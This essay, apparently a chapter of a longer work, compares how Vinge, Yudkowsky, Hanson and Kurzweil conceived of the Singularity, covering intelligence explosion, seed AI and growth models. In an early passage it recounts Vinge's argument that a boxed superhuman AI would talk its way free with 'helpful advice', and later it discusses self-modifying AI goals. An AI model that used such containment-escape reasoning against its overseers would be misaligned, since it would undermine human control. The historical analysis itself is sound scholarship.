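Vinge's distinction between weak and strong superhumanity partly provides this. He draws it when discussing whether anyone could prevent or contain the Singularity. He thought prevention was hopeless because every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, and a law against it would only ensure that someone else got there first.

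Eric Drexler accepted that superhuman machines were coming, but thought people could confine them and examine their results safely. Vinge replied with a thought experiment in which you are locked in your house with limited access to data from outside, and your captors think a million times more slowly than you do. You would live through a year in about 32 seconds of their time. Vinge had little doubt that, over some years of your time, you would think of "helpful advice" that would also set you free. The other option was to build rules into the machine's mind. Vinge thought rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less able than one without them, so competition would favour the more dangerous kind.

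The prisoner in this example is only an ordinary person who thinks very quickly, which Vinge called weak superhumanity. Strong superhumanity would be more than a human-equivalent mind at a higher clock speed. To explain the difference, Vinge imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and asked: "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He added that the result might be different if the dog's mind were first cleverly rewired. Strong superhumanity therefore requires a change in how the mind works.

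Vinge found it hard to say what a strongly superhuman mind would be like, but he guessed that it would probably be a society of many parts, some very competent on their own. The parts would communicate at widely varying rates, some far faster than speech or writing. They might copy and merge pieces of themselves, and the self-aware portion might grow or shrink to suit the problem. In such a world it would no longer be clear where one person ends and another begins. He thought this would make the new era too strange for our ideas of good and evil, which assume separate and unchanging minds.

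Vinge's case rests on strong superhumanity because he thought a sped-up human mind would still have human limits. He thought it would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time, which at a million times normal speed is tens of thousands of years of experience. In his September 1998 message, he applied the same reasoning to uploads. If engineers only ran them faster, the uploads "would not become much greater within themselves", and even immortality would leave them within the limits of the original blueprint. But he granted that, to the outside world, a form of superhumanity would exist.

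That concession matters more than it seems to. The dog analogy understates what speed would add to human minds, because human insights, unlike a dog's, accumulate. People went from stone tools to computers with much the same brains, which was Hanson's point against the simulation argument. A community of uploaded scientists running a thousand times faster could do a thousand years of thinking in a year, and there is good reason to expect that their insights would accumulate too.

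Vinge's two main arguments concern different kinds of mind. The simulation argument is about speed, so it requires only weakly superhuman minds. If they could also get their experiments done quickly, they might produce Verticality without any mind better in kind than ours. Vinge's claim that our models of the future fail requires strong superhumanity, since we have at least some idea of what very fast humans would want and do. He did not separate these arguments in 1993, when he still expected speed and strangeness to arrive together.

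### The two propositions of 1998

In 1993 Vinge announced that the human era would end shortly after the creation of superhuman intelligence, and in a 1995 *Wired* interview, collected by Elon University, he said that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". By September 1998 he was much more cautious and had reduced his thesis to the two propositions he gave Hanson's commenters, that superhuman intelligence could plausibly arrive soon and that its progress would be harder to understand than ours. His intuition still favoured the stronger claim, but he no longer asked others to accept it.

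Vinge also dropped speed from the thesis. He told Bostrom that Verticality was just a plausible side effect of superintelligence, and in the forwarded message he wrote that the two propositions did not specify the form of the posthuman world. A takeoff might be hard or soft, or might never happen. In his 2003 notes, a hard takeoff takes a few hundred hours, and a soft one takes decades or perhaps more than a century.

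Vinge still had opinions about which outcome was likely. He called it "really foolish" to bet, but ranked them anyway as of the morning of 15 September 1998, without giving probabilities:

| Rank | Outcome | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Superhuman intelligence arises in fine-grained distributed systems, made of many small networked parts | Very hard takeoff |
| 2 | No Singularity, because we never learn to manage the complexity of software | None |
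| 3 (tied) | Intelligence amplification | Perhaps slow to develop, then possibly explosive |
| 3 (tied) | "Metaman", humanity and its technology as one compound creature | Probably very gentle |

A single superhuman computer is not on the list by name, although Vinge thought AI had a high chance of leading to a hard takeoff. The outcomes he counted as a Singularity range from very abrupt to very gentle, but all of them include some kind of superhuman mind. This is what one would expect if superhuman intelligence, rather than speed, defines the event. Vinge, who popularized the word, put "no Singularity" in second place.

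The restatement exasperated Hanson. In his 16 September reply, also titled *Singularity*, he wrote that Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon superhumans would appear and how fast things would then change, but had left those opinions out of his concept of the Singularity and was unwilling to elaborate on or defend them. He compared Vinge to Drexler, who he thought had also never publicly defended his private opinions about the speed of nanotechnology.

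Hanson was right about speed. Neither proposition would help anyone judge whether the transition would take a hundred hours or a hundred years, and the difference matters enormously for what people should do. Vinge ranked a very hard takeoff first. He should have defended such a dramatic forecast, but he gave almost no argument for it beyond the simulation analogy, which Hanson had already questioned.

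But Hanson's summary, that "big changes will come when we get superhumans", leaves out part of what Vinge said. The first proposition does concern timing, although it claims only that an early arrival is plausible. The second concerns the kind of change. Vinge predicted progress that we would find harder to understand than earlier progress. He could turn out to be wrong about that, but it is a different claim from predicting big changes. If a country becomes ten times richer, its economists may still understand perfectly well how it happened.

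In his reply to Sandberg, Vinge also suggested two signs that the Singularity was approaching. The most effective research organisations would not run badly short of scientists and engineers, and technological unemployment would last, instead of jobs moving from one sector to another. Both signs fit his thesis because they would mean that something other than people was doing more of the thinking.

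Michael Lorrey, another list member, had argued that the Singularity will always lie in the future, because our intelligence will grow as we approach it and let us see further. On 19 September Vinge agreed that a person who became greater than human would think of it as a horizon. He still preferred "singularity", because the change would very likely be as great as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human, and the human mind, though flexible enough to cope with past horizons, might not cope with this one. He also doubted that the person who arrived would be the one who set out. An embryo becomes a child, but he found it odd to describe this as an embryo moving towards its horizon.

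This reply gives the second proposition more content than Hanson allowed, but it does not fully answer Bostrom's complaint that unpredictability depends on the observer. Vinge accepted that enhanced people might cope easily with the change, so his Singularity remains a break for only some people.

The restatement has a further gap that Hanson did not mention. The second proposition is that superhuman intelligence would make progress harder to understand, which leaves open whether anything else could. Anyone who accepts both propositions can still believe that ordinary human progress might one day become just as hard to follow, as von Neumann seems to have thought. To rule this out, Vinge needs the argument from complexity, which he still relied on in 1998 when he told Chislenko that without superhuman intelligence progress would run "along circumscribed paths".

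## Yudkowsky: a machine that improves itself can start below human level

Good and Vinge both thought the runaway would begin with a superhuman mind. Eliezer Yudkowsky thought it could begin with a program that was not yet superhuman, if the program could improve its own design and use each improvement to find another. He focused on this positive feedback, which he thought could produce superhuman minds.

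### Feedback as the essence

Yudkowsky came across the idea in a library copy of Vinge's *True Names*. He recalled in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* that one sentence in the book convinced him Vinge was right, and that he knew at once how he would spend the rest of his life. A few months later, at seventeen, he published the essay "Staring into the Singularity". Yudkowsky (1996), in *Sites*, announced it as an attempt to "forcibly drive home" how incomprehensible beings smarter than humans would be. The essay also offered an interim meaning of life, which was to reach the Singularity as fast as possible.

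Two days before the announcement, Yudkowsky wrote on the Extropians list that the "essence of the Singularity" was that smarter beings are better able to invent still smarter ones. For Vinge, the essence was superhumanity itself. In September 1998, Yudkowsky nevertheless described his own concept as an instance of Vinge's. He said it kept superhuman intelligence, unknowability and a change in the basic rules, and added positive feedback as a fourth principle. But in his comment for Hanson's exchange he gave feedback priority, writing that runaway positive feedback "defines the Singularity".

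"Staring into the Singularity" is best known for its version of the speed explosion, in which computers design ever faster computers. One later version, which Papworth (2005) quotes in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, gives the date as 2021. By 1998 Yudkowsky was calling the calculation an illustration, partly because it covered only speed, not improvements in the quality of thought.

The essay also defined smartness as a measure of what a mind finds obvious, what it can understand and what it can invent, a definition Yudkowsky quoted on the list in December 1996. He then imagined a "Perceptual Transcend", a step after which everything a mind could once understand with effort becomes obvious. After one such step, a mind could take in all of human knowledge at a glance, as we take in a picture. Yudkowsky admitted that he had invented the concept in about thirty seconds. He thought enough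 computing power would make such a step fairly easy to engineer, because programmers could automate existing chains of thought without discovering new kinds.

### Horizon and Transcend

In his 1998 comment, Yudkowsky divided the Singularity into two stages. The first, which he called Horizon, begins when the first transhuman, a mind that surpasses humans in at least one area, starts to affect history. Technology then raises intelligence, and greater intelligence improves technology. Yudkowsky thought this could go on for a generation, with faster progress and growing wealth but also social upheaval and the threat of war fought with nanotechnology.

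The second stage, Transcend, begins when someone writes a self-improving program, which Yudkowsky called a seed AI. He guessed that the transhumans of the first stage would usually need less than a year to write one. During Horizon, people still have to build each new technology and learn to use it before it can help with the next. A self-improving program avoids most of this delay because each improvement is made to the program that will make the next one. Yudkowsky wrote that the whole process could take a fraction of a second and that the seed "can be far less than human".

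Yudkowsky thought that ordinary programmers might write the seed and skip Horizon, in which case this account would not begin with superhuman minds. He preferred this route because it would avoid the dangers of the first stage. Transhuman programmers were a fallback in case the job was too hard for unenhanced humans.

### Why the seed could be less than human

In November 1999, Yudkowsky defined a seed AI as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and its architecture (the way its parts fit together). By his definition, it redesigns itself to be more intelligent, uses the new intelligence to redesign itself again, and continues until it reaches the limits of its hardware or can create "rapid infrastructure", by which he meant nanotechnology.

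People often doubted that anyone could program a machine as intelligent as a human. Yudkowsky replied in his comment that nobody had to, since "an acorn is not a tree". In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) argued that to rewrite itself, a program mainly needs to understand program architecture, and that it could be bad at nearly everything else people do.

Yudkowsky had two reasons to expect programs to be good at programming. The first was that people are badly equipped for it. They have a visual cortex that lets them grasp shapes without effort, but no "codic cortex" that does the same for code. Yudkowsky (1999), in *The Plan to Singularity*, compared a human programmer to a blind painter. A designer could give a program a codic cortex.

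His other reason was that a program could combine human-style thought with the speed of an ordinary computer. He imagined the chess champion Garry Kasparov merged with Deep Blue, able to wonder how to get a queen to a certain square and examine a million moves a fraction of a second later. Yudkowsky concluded that a program with only part of human thought might match a human overall, and that one with all of it would already be well past us.

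The nearest thing to a seed AI at the time was Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that could revise its own rules of thumb. It had produced promising results in games and circuit design, and Yudkowsky wrote that he would have given a 5% chance of a Singularity when Lenat ran it. But Eurisko could not program itself to handle new subjects. Yudkowsky expected other programs to get stuck at the same point, able to tune their existing parts but not to design new ones.

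To get past this point, a program has to design a mind, which human AI researchers did not know how to do in 1998. It is hard to see how a program "far less than human" in every respect could manage it. Yudkowsky's claim is more plausible if the seed is below human level in most things but at or above it in programming. Programming would then be the kind of self-amplifying ability that Chalmers later described. The seed's gains would spread to other fields only if it could write itself new abilities, which Yudkowsky thought it could do once it understood its own architecture.

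The idea of self-improving software is older than Yudkowsky. Yampolskiy (2015) writes in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* that computer scientists have dreamed of such software since their field began, and he analyses its computational limits.

### Gains that support further gains

Whether a seed AI takes off depends on how much each improvement contributes to the next. In a message of 18 September 1998 in Finney and colleagues, Yudkowsky called an improvement a "supporting increment" if it supports further progress. For example, a program that makes its own code faster frees computing power to look for further speedups. Better processors can likewise provide the intelligence to design even better ones.

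*Singularity Analysis* describes the process in terms of power, efficiency and intelligence. Power is the raw computing available to the program, and efficiency is how much intelligence the program gets out of that power. A more intelligent program can optimise its own code better, which raises its efficiency and so its intelligence. Power stays roughly fixed in the short run, so at first the program can improve only by becoming more efficient.

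If the gains shrink too quickly, as in the halving series that Chalmers raised, the program stalls, which Yudkowsky called a bottleneck. If each gain leads to another at least as large, the process keeps going. He called the level at which this begins the "Transcend Point". Later the program becomes intelligent enough to improve its hardware too, and its power starts to rise along with its efficiency.

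Yudkowsky did not claim to know where self-improvement would end. He said it might go on forever, reach infinity in a finite time, or stop at some level unimaginably far above human intelligence. If it stopped lower than that, he would call it an inflexion point and not a Singularity. In his account, the process therefore still had to reach superintelligence to count as a Singularity.

*Singularity Analysis* was partly a reply to Max More, who expected human-level AI but doubted that it would quickly become vastly more intelligent. Yudkowsky called this the best objection anyone had raised. He strengthened it by adding that all humans have roughly the same level of intelligence, so that level might be a universal bottleneck where machines would stop too. He answered that genes direct the wiring of our brains and human intelligence has never been able to redesign itself, so our level is little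 evidence of where a self-designing mind would stop.

This is a good answer to the idea of a universal bottleneck, but it gives no reason to think that a program would get past human level. Yudkowsky admitted that More could be right and that a seed AI might stay at human level through two or three doublings of computer power, though he thought ten years was the upper limit. His best guess was a bottleneck followed by a "sharp snap upwards" that would begin below human level and rapidly pass it. He called the whole document a series of educated guesses, and it contains no measurements of how much one improvement helps with the next. Hanson had pointed out in 1996 that improving minds might get harder faster than the minds got smarter.

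### What has to come first

| Author | What starts the runaway | Place of superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Good | A machine that surpasses every human at every intellectual activity | Starting condition |
| Vinge | A superhuman mind, by any of four routes | Starting condition, and the essence of the event |
| Yudkowsky | A process that improves itself, such as a seed AI | Result |

Good's machine is a capable designer by definition. Yudkowsky starts with a much weaker program, so he has to show that it could do useful design work on itself, and his only example of such a program was Eurisko.

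His version would also give people less warning. On Good's account, people would see a machine outperform them at everything before the explosion began. A seed AI might look unimpressive to everyone except its programmers until shortly before it passed human level.

Yudkowsky later moved his definition closer to Vinge's. In a March 2000 letter to *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, which he reposted to the list the next year, he denied that "Singularity" had historically meant the rushing pace of change. *The Plan to Singularity* uses the Singularity Institute's definition, based on smarter-than-human intelligence, and treats seed AI as the way to get there. He now used feedback to explain how the Singularity would happen, rather than to define it.

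### The forecasts of 1998

Hanson asked what evidence supported such a fast change. He listed growth processes that might serve as comparisons, including the evolution of life, the growth of cities, scientific progress and AI research itself. On 17 September 1998, Yudkowsky replied that he accepted none of them, because specific facts about minds and machines would determine what happened. He had already argued on 11 September that nobody could support or challenge the idea of a seed AI without a specific design to discuss.

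When Hanson also asked for a concise statement of the theory, Yudkowsky gave the hypothesis that transhuman intelligence would go very quickly from around five times human intelligence to nanotechnology and billions of times human intelligence. This version starts above human level, so it covers only the later part of a seed AI's path. Yudkowsky added that only people with technical knowledge could access the valid reasons for believing it. That was a poor answer, since the technical knowledge concerned a design that nobody had built. He also listed some outcomes he could not rule out, including nuclear war and a superintelligence that destroys itself or leaves the universe.

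The next day he made claims that are much easier to check:

- With computing power equal to a human brain and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he thought he could have a transhuman AI running within five years.
- With substantially less computing power, such as a large fraction of the Internet of 1998, it would probably take ten years.
- The Singularity would follow between one hour and one year after the transhuman AI.

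He concluded that humanity had passed "the point of no return in 1996", since its existing computers were already enough.

Yudkowsky never received funding on the scale of the Manhattan Project, so the first two claims remain untested as he stated them. If the second claim was right, a project that started in 1998 would have succeeded by about 2008. The first claim would have required unusually expensive hardware, since Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, did not expect cheap machines with the brain's power until the 2020s.

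The third claim, that a Singularity could happen within hours, is the most dramatic and has the weakest support. It requires a very fast way to build new hardware. Yudkowsky relied on Drexler for that part and wrote that he himself had only an amateur's grasp of nanotechnology.

Yudkowsky's dates for the Singularity were targets. He had T-shirts that read "Singularity 2005", and *The Plan to Singularity* aimed for 2010, or preferably 2005. Its one prediction about timing was that 2010 was the probable deadline for getting ahead of more destructive technologies, chiefly nanotechnology. By then there had been neither a transhuman AI nor a nanotechnological war, though Yudkowsky had allowed that both technologies might develop more slowly.

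### The Singularity Institute

By 1999 Yudkowsky was trying to cause the Singularity as well as predict it. *Singularitarianism*, by steven0461, Trenor and Kaj_Sotala, says that Mark Plus coined the term and Yudkowsky narrowed its meaning. *The Singularitarian Principles* describes a Singularitarian as someone who thinks creating a greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and works to bring it about.

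*The Plan to Singularity* proposed that volunteers develop an open-source AI architecture, because Yudkowsky then thought a mind was too complex for any one project with realistic funding. An industry would grow up around the architecture by selling tools that made software cheaper to write. A nonprofit, with one or two full-time developers at first, would pay for the prototype and later for the final seed AI.

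In July 2000, Yudkowsky and others founded the nonprofit, the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In a note added to the plan, Yudkowsky called much of it obsolete. A private research team would now design the seed AI in three stages, he wrote, and the AI industry might be unnecessary. He attributed the change to a better understanding of seed AI and referred readers to his new design paper. In *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a published*, he described that paper as a discussion of how to build a general intelligence that can understand and rewrite its own source code.

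### Whether it would find the right goals

A program that rewrites itself might also rewrite its goals, a possibility Yudkowsky welcomed in the 1990s. He argued in December 1996 that people pursue most goals for the sake of other goals, and that a sufficiently intelligent mind would question every goal until it found one that justified itself. If such a goal existed, he reasoned, it would be the same for everyone, much as a correct explanation of consciousness would apply to all minds. He concluded that the "Powers", his word for superintelligences, would be ethical.

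In his 1998 comment, he went further and announced that his first allegiance was to the Singularity, not to humanity. He said he could not work out the ultimate good himself, so he would help create minds that could. If they exterminated us, he argued, it would be for reasons we would accept if we were as intelligent as they were. He acknowledged that this argument assumes moral questions have true answers, and that he "could be suicidally wrong" if they don't.

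Yudkowsky also had a practical argument against giving an AI fixed goals. A program told to "serve humans" might come to use "humans" or "serve" in a sense its makers never intended, and it would keep following the order. He preferred to give the AI only provisional goals, each supported by reasoning. If the reasoning went wrong, he expected the goals to collapse and the machine to stop.

Bostrom disagreed in his own comment. He thought a superintelligence would keep the values its creators gave it, and could without contradiction devote itself to turning the universe into park benches. Nobody was likely to choose that goal, but intelligence alone would not rule it out. Bostrom had found the gap in Yudkowsky's argument, which is that even if there are moral truths and a superintelligence knows all of them, it still needs some reason to act on them.

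By June 2001, Yudkowsky no longer relied on intelligence to produce good goals. In *The Plan to Singularity*, he had expected the seed AI to improve itself until it could "decide what to do next". In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) described the design features an AI would need to be benevolent, and treated the differences between its psychology and ours as partly up to its designers.

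In February 2002, Yudkowsky estimated that 80% of the work of building a seed AI would be creating general intelligence, 10% making the AI improve itself and 10% making it Friendly. He had helped to found an institute to bring about the Singularity, but *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a later paper by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, gave the institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

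## Hanson and Kurzweil: the Singularity as faster growth

The economist Robin Hanson and the inventor Ray Kurzweil started from the pace of progress, whereas Yudkowsky started from self-improving machines and inferred that progress would be rapid. Hanson studied the growth of the world economy, and Kurzweil studied technology, especially computers. Both used "Singularity" mainly to mean what Bostrom calls Verticality, so whether it requires superintelligence depends on what could make growth that fast.

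### Impatience and wealth

Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, used "singularity" to mean a period of extremely rapid growth. Over the previous few centuries, world population had doubled about every 70 years and consumption per person about every 35. Computing power had doubled every two years for half a century, and many enthusiasts thought the whole economy would soon grow as fast. Hanson asked what a technology would have to do to cause this.

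Hanson treated growth as a matter of supply and demand for capital, which is anything that helps to make products people want, such as a factory or a musician's skill. An economy grows when people use capital to make more capital. Technology determines what each possible investment project would return. Investors fund the best projects first and stop at the one that pays just enough to be worth giving up some consumption today.

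The return people demand on an investment depends on human nature. Hanson assumed that people discount the future by about 3% a year, which halves the value of anything a generation away. He thought evolution had given us this rate, because a child shares only half of a parent's genes. People who expect to be richer later also have less reason to save, so each percentage point of growth in consumption adds about a point to the return they demand. Investors also keep only part of what a project produces, since other people copy it or benefit in other ways.

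The model needs only a few symbols. Let p be the discount rate, g the growth of consumption per person, and n the growth of population. Let s be the share of capital that people use to make more capital, A the total return on the worst project anyone undertakes, and i the fraction of that return the investor keeps. Investors receive iA and demand p + g. The whole economy grows at sA, which must equal g + n. Combining these gives

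A = (p − n) / (i − s)

For 1995, Hanson used p = 3% and n = 1.4%, and "somewhat arbitrarily" set i at 50%. The 1995 row below is his estimate, and the other rows follow from the formula.

| Share of capital making more capital | Return on the worst project | Growth in consumption per person |
|---|---|---|
| 34% (1995) | 10% | 2% |
| 40% | 16% | 5% |
| 45% | 32% | 13% |
| 49% | 160% | 77% |

The share can't reach 50%, because at 50% investors would earn a return no higher than the economy's growth rate, which is too little to make up for their impatience.

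Well below that limit, the economy is in what Hanson called the slow mode. Impatience holds growth back, and better technology mostly leads people to invest a larger share of their capital, while the return hardly changes. Close to the limit, the economy is in the fast mode. The world's wealth limits investment, and the share invested has almost no room to rise, so better technology produces much higher returns and much faster growth.

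Hanson estimated that the share was 13% of its maximum in 1750, 34% in 1825, 50% in 1905 and 68% in 1995. If it kept rising at that pace, it would approach 100% around 2150, so he thought the economy might enter the fast mode in about a century and a half. This projection extrapolates from four points, and the 1750 figure is based on only two countries. Hanson called the outcome "possible, though not obvious". In his account, growth could become very fast without superhuman minds, because ordinary technologies would accumulate until there were enough good projects to absorb nearly all the capital that people will invest.

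### What a single technology would have to do

Hanson doubted that any one invention, however spectacular, could bring the switch forward. Investors rarely own a long-term right to a project, so they race for it, starting as soon as it is barely worth starting. The race uses up most of the extra return. Microsoft's control of PC operating systems gave it many profitable opportunities, but companies had earlier competed all the harder for that position because it was worth so much.

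A technology that makes a moderate number of projects far more productive may therefore leave growth unchanged if investors anticipate it. To raise growth sharply, a technology has to raise the return on the worst project that anyone in the world undertakes, which means improving almost every kind of capital at once.

Bottlenecks make this difficult. Most production needs land, energy, skilled people, machines, distribution and official permission, so a huge improvement in one usually does little for the final product. If generating electricity became almost free, the short-term effect would be minor, because consumers pay mostly for its transport. In 1998, computers were getting cheaper very quickly, but training people who understood both computers and the businesses that used them was not.

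Hanson asked anyone who expected a technology to cause a singularity to explain, in standard economic terms, how it would meet these conditions. Vinge, Good and Yudkowsky had not done so. They had argued that a superhuman designer would produce better designs, but this does not show that the worst investment in the world would start to earn high returns. Machines that replaced human labour could have a broad enough effect, because nearly every project uses labour. Hanson took up that case later the same year.

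### Hunting, farming, industry

Hanson also tried to predict the next change in growth from the previous ones. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised until the end of 2000) models world output over two million years. Nobody recorded output for most of that time, but the economic historian Brad De Long had estimated it from population, since consumption per person stayed roughly constant for most of history. Hanson replaced De Long's oldest figures with newer ones based on genetic evidence, which gave him 54 data points.

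Hanson used a few exponential growth modes, while most others who had modelled such long records used hyperbolas. Each mode had its own doubling time and started small inside the economy that the previous mode had built. He combined two modes x and y with the formula (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a). When a is 1, the formula adds them. A large a makes the switch to the faster mode sudden, and an a near zero makes it very gradual.

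Hanson's preferred version, in the May 2000 revision, had three economic modes. He put the growth of animal brains before them for comparison, though brain size is not a kind of economic output.

| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times |
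| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 145 times |

The transition to farming was sharp, presumably because farmers and hunters competed for the same land. The transition to industry was so gradual that, by this measure, it was still going on when Hanson wrote. This is why the table gives industry a doubling time of 6.3 years even though the world economy was doubling about every 15 years.

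Hanson then supposed that the next speed-up would resemble one of the last three. Dividing 6.3 years by each of those speed-ups gives a doubling time of 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. In his example, a new growth mode would first have a noticeable effect in 2041, and by 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the two million years before 2040. The date was much less certain than the speed. Two methods gave 1976 and 1996, which had already passed, and others gave 2067, 2072, 2075 and 2120.

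None of this relies on a new kind of mind. Hanson suggested that a faster mode may not begin until the economy reaches a certain size or density, or until some technology becomes cheap enough. He thought the industrial mode might have come from networks of specialists who shared knowledge, because the number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750. Farming and industry each sped up growth more than a hundredfold, and people had much the same brains before and after. This is good evidence that enormous accelerations can happen without superintelligence, though the next one may still require it.

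In *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, Hanson (2000) told the Extropians list that he now basically predicted a "singularity" in the next century. Eighteen months earlier he had concluded that Vinge's concept meant little more than "big changes". These positions don't really conflict, because in *Singularity*, a message of 27 September 1998, he said he had never denied that a Singularity would happen. He denied only that its proponents had made clear what it was or given a coherent argument for it, and his own version was at least specific enough to be proved wrong.

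Hanson's forecast of the world economy's next doubling time changed repeatedly. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (June 1998), Hanson put it between one month and four years. By that autumn he was citing a median forecast of one to two years, starting around 2025. In the spring of 2000 he put it at weeks, which he called "a fantastic and radical prediction". In the final version, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he put it at days and said the evidence only "weakly suggests" this. The forecast moved because Hanson had changed his data and his formula, while the world economy had changed little in those thirty months.

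In one useful check, Hanson used only data up to 1900 to see how much growth each version of the model would have predicted for the twentieth century. A simpler version, which just adds four exponential modes, predicted growth by a factor of 35, close to the actual 37. His preferred version predicted a factor of only 22, because it put the arrival of industry about forty years too late.

World output has since grown more slowly than Hanson's preferred formula implies. The formula gives a doubling time of about 14 years in 2000, falling to about 12.5 years by 2020. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020), a study of the same long record, reports that output took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019. Growth was faster when Hanson wrote, and the doubling time shows no sign of approaching 6.3 years. This weakens the forecast of a two-week doubling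 time, which Hanson got by dividing the 6.3 years. His simpler version, which gives industry a doubling time of 15 years, fits the recent past better, but it allows the next mode a doubling time anywhere from about two and a half weeks to four years.

### Machines that only replace workers

Hal Finney pointed out on the list that a trend deserves little trust without a model of why it should continue. Hanson still gave this trend substantial weight, but he granted that a model would add confidence, and he sketched one in his message of 27 September. He suggested that the slow growth of the labour force limits economic growth, and that uploads or AIs would remove this limit. Three days later he announced that he had worked the idea out formally in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (1998). He did not share Vinge's view that such a world would be beyond our understanding, and the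 paper analyses it with a standard growth model.

Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* starts with the production function Y = A·Lᵅ·Kᵝ·Mᵞ. Output Y depends on the general level of technology A, labour L, ordinary computers M, and all other capital K. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. Hanson's one unusual step was to set L = H + U, where H is human labour and U is the labour of machines that can do the same jobs.

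While such machines are too expensive, U is zero. Hanson used deliberately cautious figures. Labour had an exponent of 0.25, other capital 0.5 and computers 0.02. Population grew by 1.5% a year and general technology by 1%, and computer prices halved every two years, a continuous rate of about 35% a year. Output then grows at

(1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 35%) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) ≈ 4.3%

which is close to the real growth of the world economy at the time. Once the machines are cheap enough to compete with people, labour becomes something that investors can buy at computer prices. Its exponent of 0.25 joins the 0.02 for computers, and population growth drops out:

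(1% + 0.27 × 35%) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) ≈ 45%

The economy now doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. At that rate it would grow about ten-thousandfold in twenty years.

No machine in this model is more intelligent than a person. One unit of machine labour does the work of one unit of human labour, and no machine designs a better one. Technology improves at the same rate as before. Growth rises because investors can add machine workers as fast as is profitable, which they can't do with human workers. So if the model is right, growth ten times faster than today's requires machines as capable as people at nearly every job, but not superintelligence. Many critics of the Singularity also doubted that such machines would ever exist.

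Hanson tried several variations. If people still preferred human service in some jobs, leaving human labour an exponent of 0.05, the doubling time would be 27 months. If machines took over jobs one at a time, their share of job types could still rise from 25% to 75% in four years under favourable assumptions. The largest change came from letting technology improve with production experience. Moving just 0.01 of the exponent from human labour to computers then eliminated steady growth, and the growth rate kept rising.

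Workers' wages fall as fast as computer prices do, possibly below what a human needs to live on. People could still become much richer on average, but only by owning the machines or other capital.

The model's weakest assumptions concern the bottlenecks that Hanson had described a few months earlier. It assumes that investors can produce any kind of capital and put it to work instantly, and it leaves out land and raw materials. A real economy would first have to build the factories that make the machines. Such a world also might not remain without superintelligence for long, since it would contain a vast number of machine researchers. But superintelligence would then result from the fast growth, as it results from self-improvement for Yudkowsky.

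### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Ray Kurzweil, whose companies made software for recognising print and speech, presented his "law of accelerating returns" in the book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil 2001) restated and developed it. According to the law, each stage of evolution, whether biological or technological, creates more capable methods that the next stage uses, so progress speeds up. Cells took billions of years to appear, major changes in animals later took tens of millions, and new technologies now take a few years. Kurzweil sees technology as a faster continuation of biological evolution.

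Kurzweil estimated that the overall rate of progress was doubling every decade. If it doubled exactly that often, the twenty-first century would contain about 15,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. He put the figure at about 20,000 because he thought the doubling time was also getting shorter. By the same measure, the whole twentieth century contained only about 25 years of progress.

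Progress in general has no agreed unit, so most of the quantitative argument is about computers. Kurzweil plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 machines, beginning with the calculators used in the 1890 US census. Before 1950, this speed doubled every three years. By 1966 it was doubling every two years, and by the time he wrote, about every year. The machines used five successive technologies, from electromechanical parts to integrated circuits. Moore's law, the regular shrinking of transistors on a chip, covers only the fifth. Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

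A short model explains the curve. Suppose the power of computers is proportional to our knowledge of how to build them, and that this knowledge accumulates in proportion to the computing power available. The result is ordinary exponential growth. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, knowledge accumulates faster still, and the result is a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. (The formula Kurzweil gives as the solution is not quite this, since its exponent rises only with the square of time. The curve he fitted to the data is a true double exponential.)

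Kurzweil used that curve to project when a thousand dollars would buy as much computing capacity as a human brain has. He estimated that capacity at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, based on 100 billion neurons with a thousand connections each and 200 calculations per second in every connection. He projected that a thousand dollars would buy the capacity of one brain around 2023 and of all human brains together around 2049.

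Unlike a hyperbola, a double exponential never reaches infinity at any particular date, and Kurzweil acknowledged that growth would stay finite. He defined the Singularity as technological change "so rapid and so profound" that it ruptures human history, but he wrote that the rupture would exist only from our present, limited perspective and that people who had merged with their machines would see a smooth curve. His Singularity therefore depends on the observer, as Bostrom said of Unpredictability, and its start is hard to date.

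### Cause or stage

Much of Kurzweil's essay treats superintelligence as a stage in a longer trend. In his account, the acceleration began with the first cells, billions of years before there was any intelligence, and machines overtake people because computing power keeps growing after it reaches the level of the brain. Edward Rothstein, in *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), a published discussion of Kurzweil's book, thought the book's most startling idea was that the speed of technological change does not depend on any particular invention. If so, it doesn't depend on the invention of superintelligence either.

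But Kurzweil also asked whether progress could keep speeding up once people could no longer think fast enough to keep up with it. He answered that unenhanced humans would clearly fall behind at some point. He then imagined a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and a thousand times faster. A year of their work would be like a millennium, and they would use some of it to make themselves more intelligent. At a million times the speed, an hour would bring a century of progress, and he called this the Singularity.

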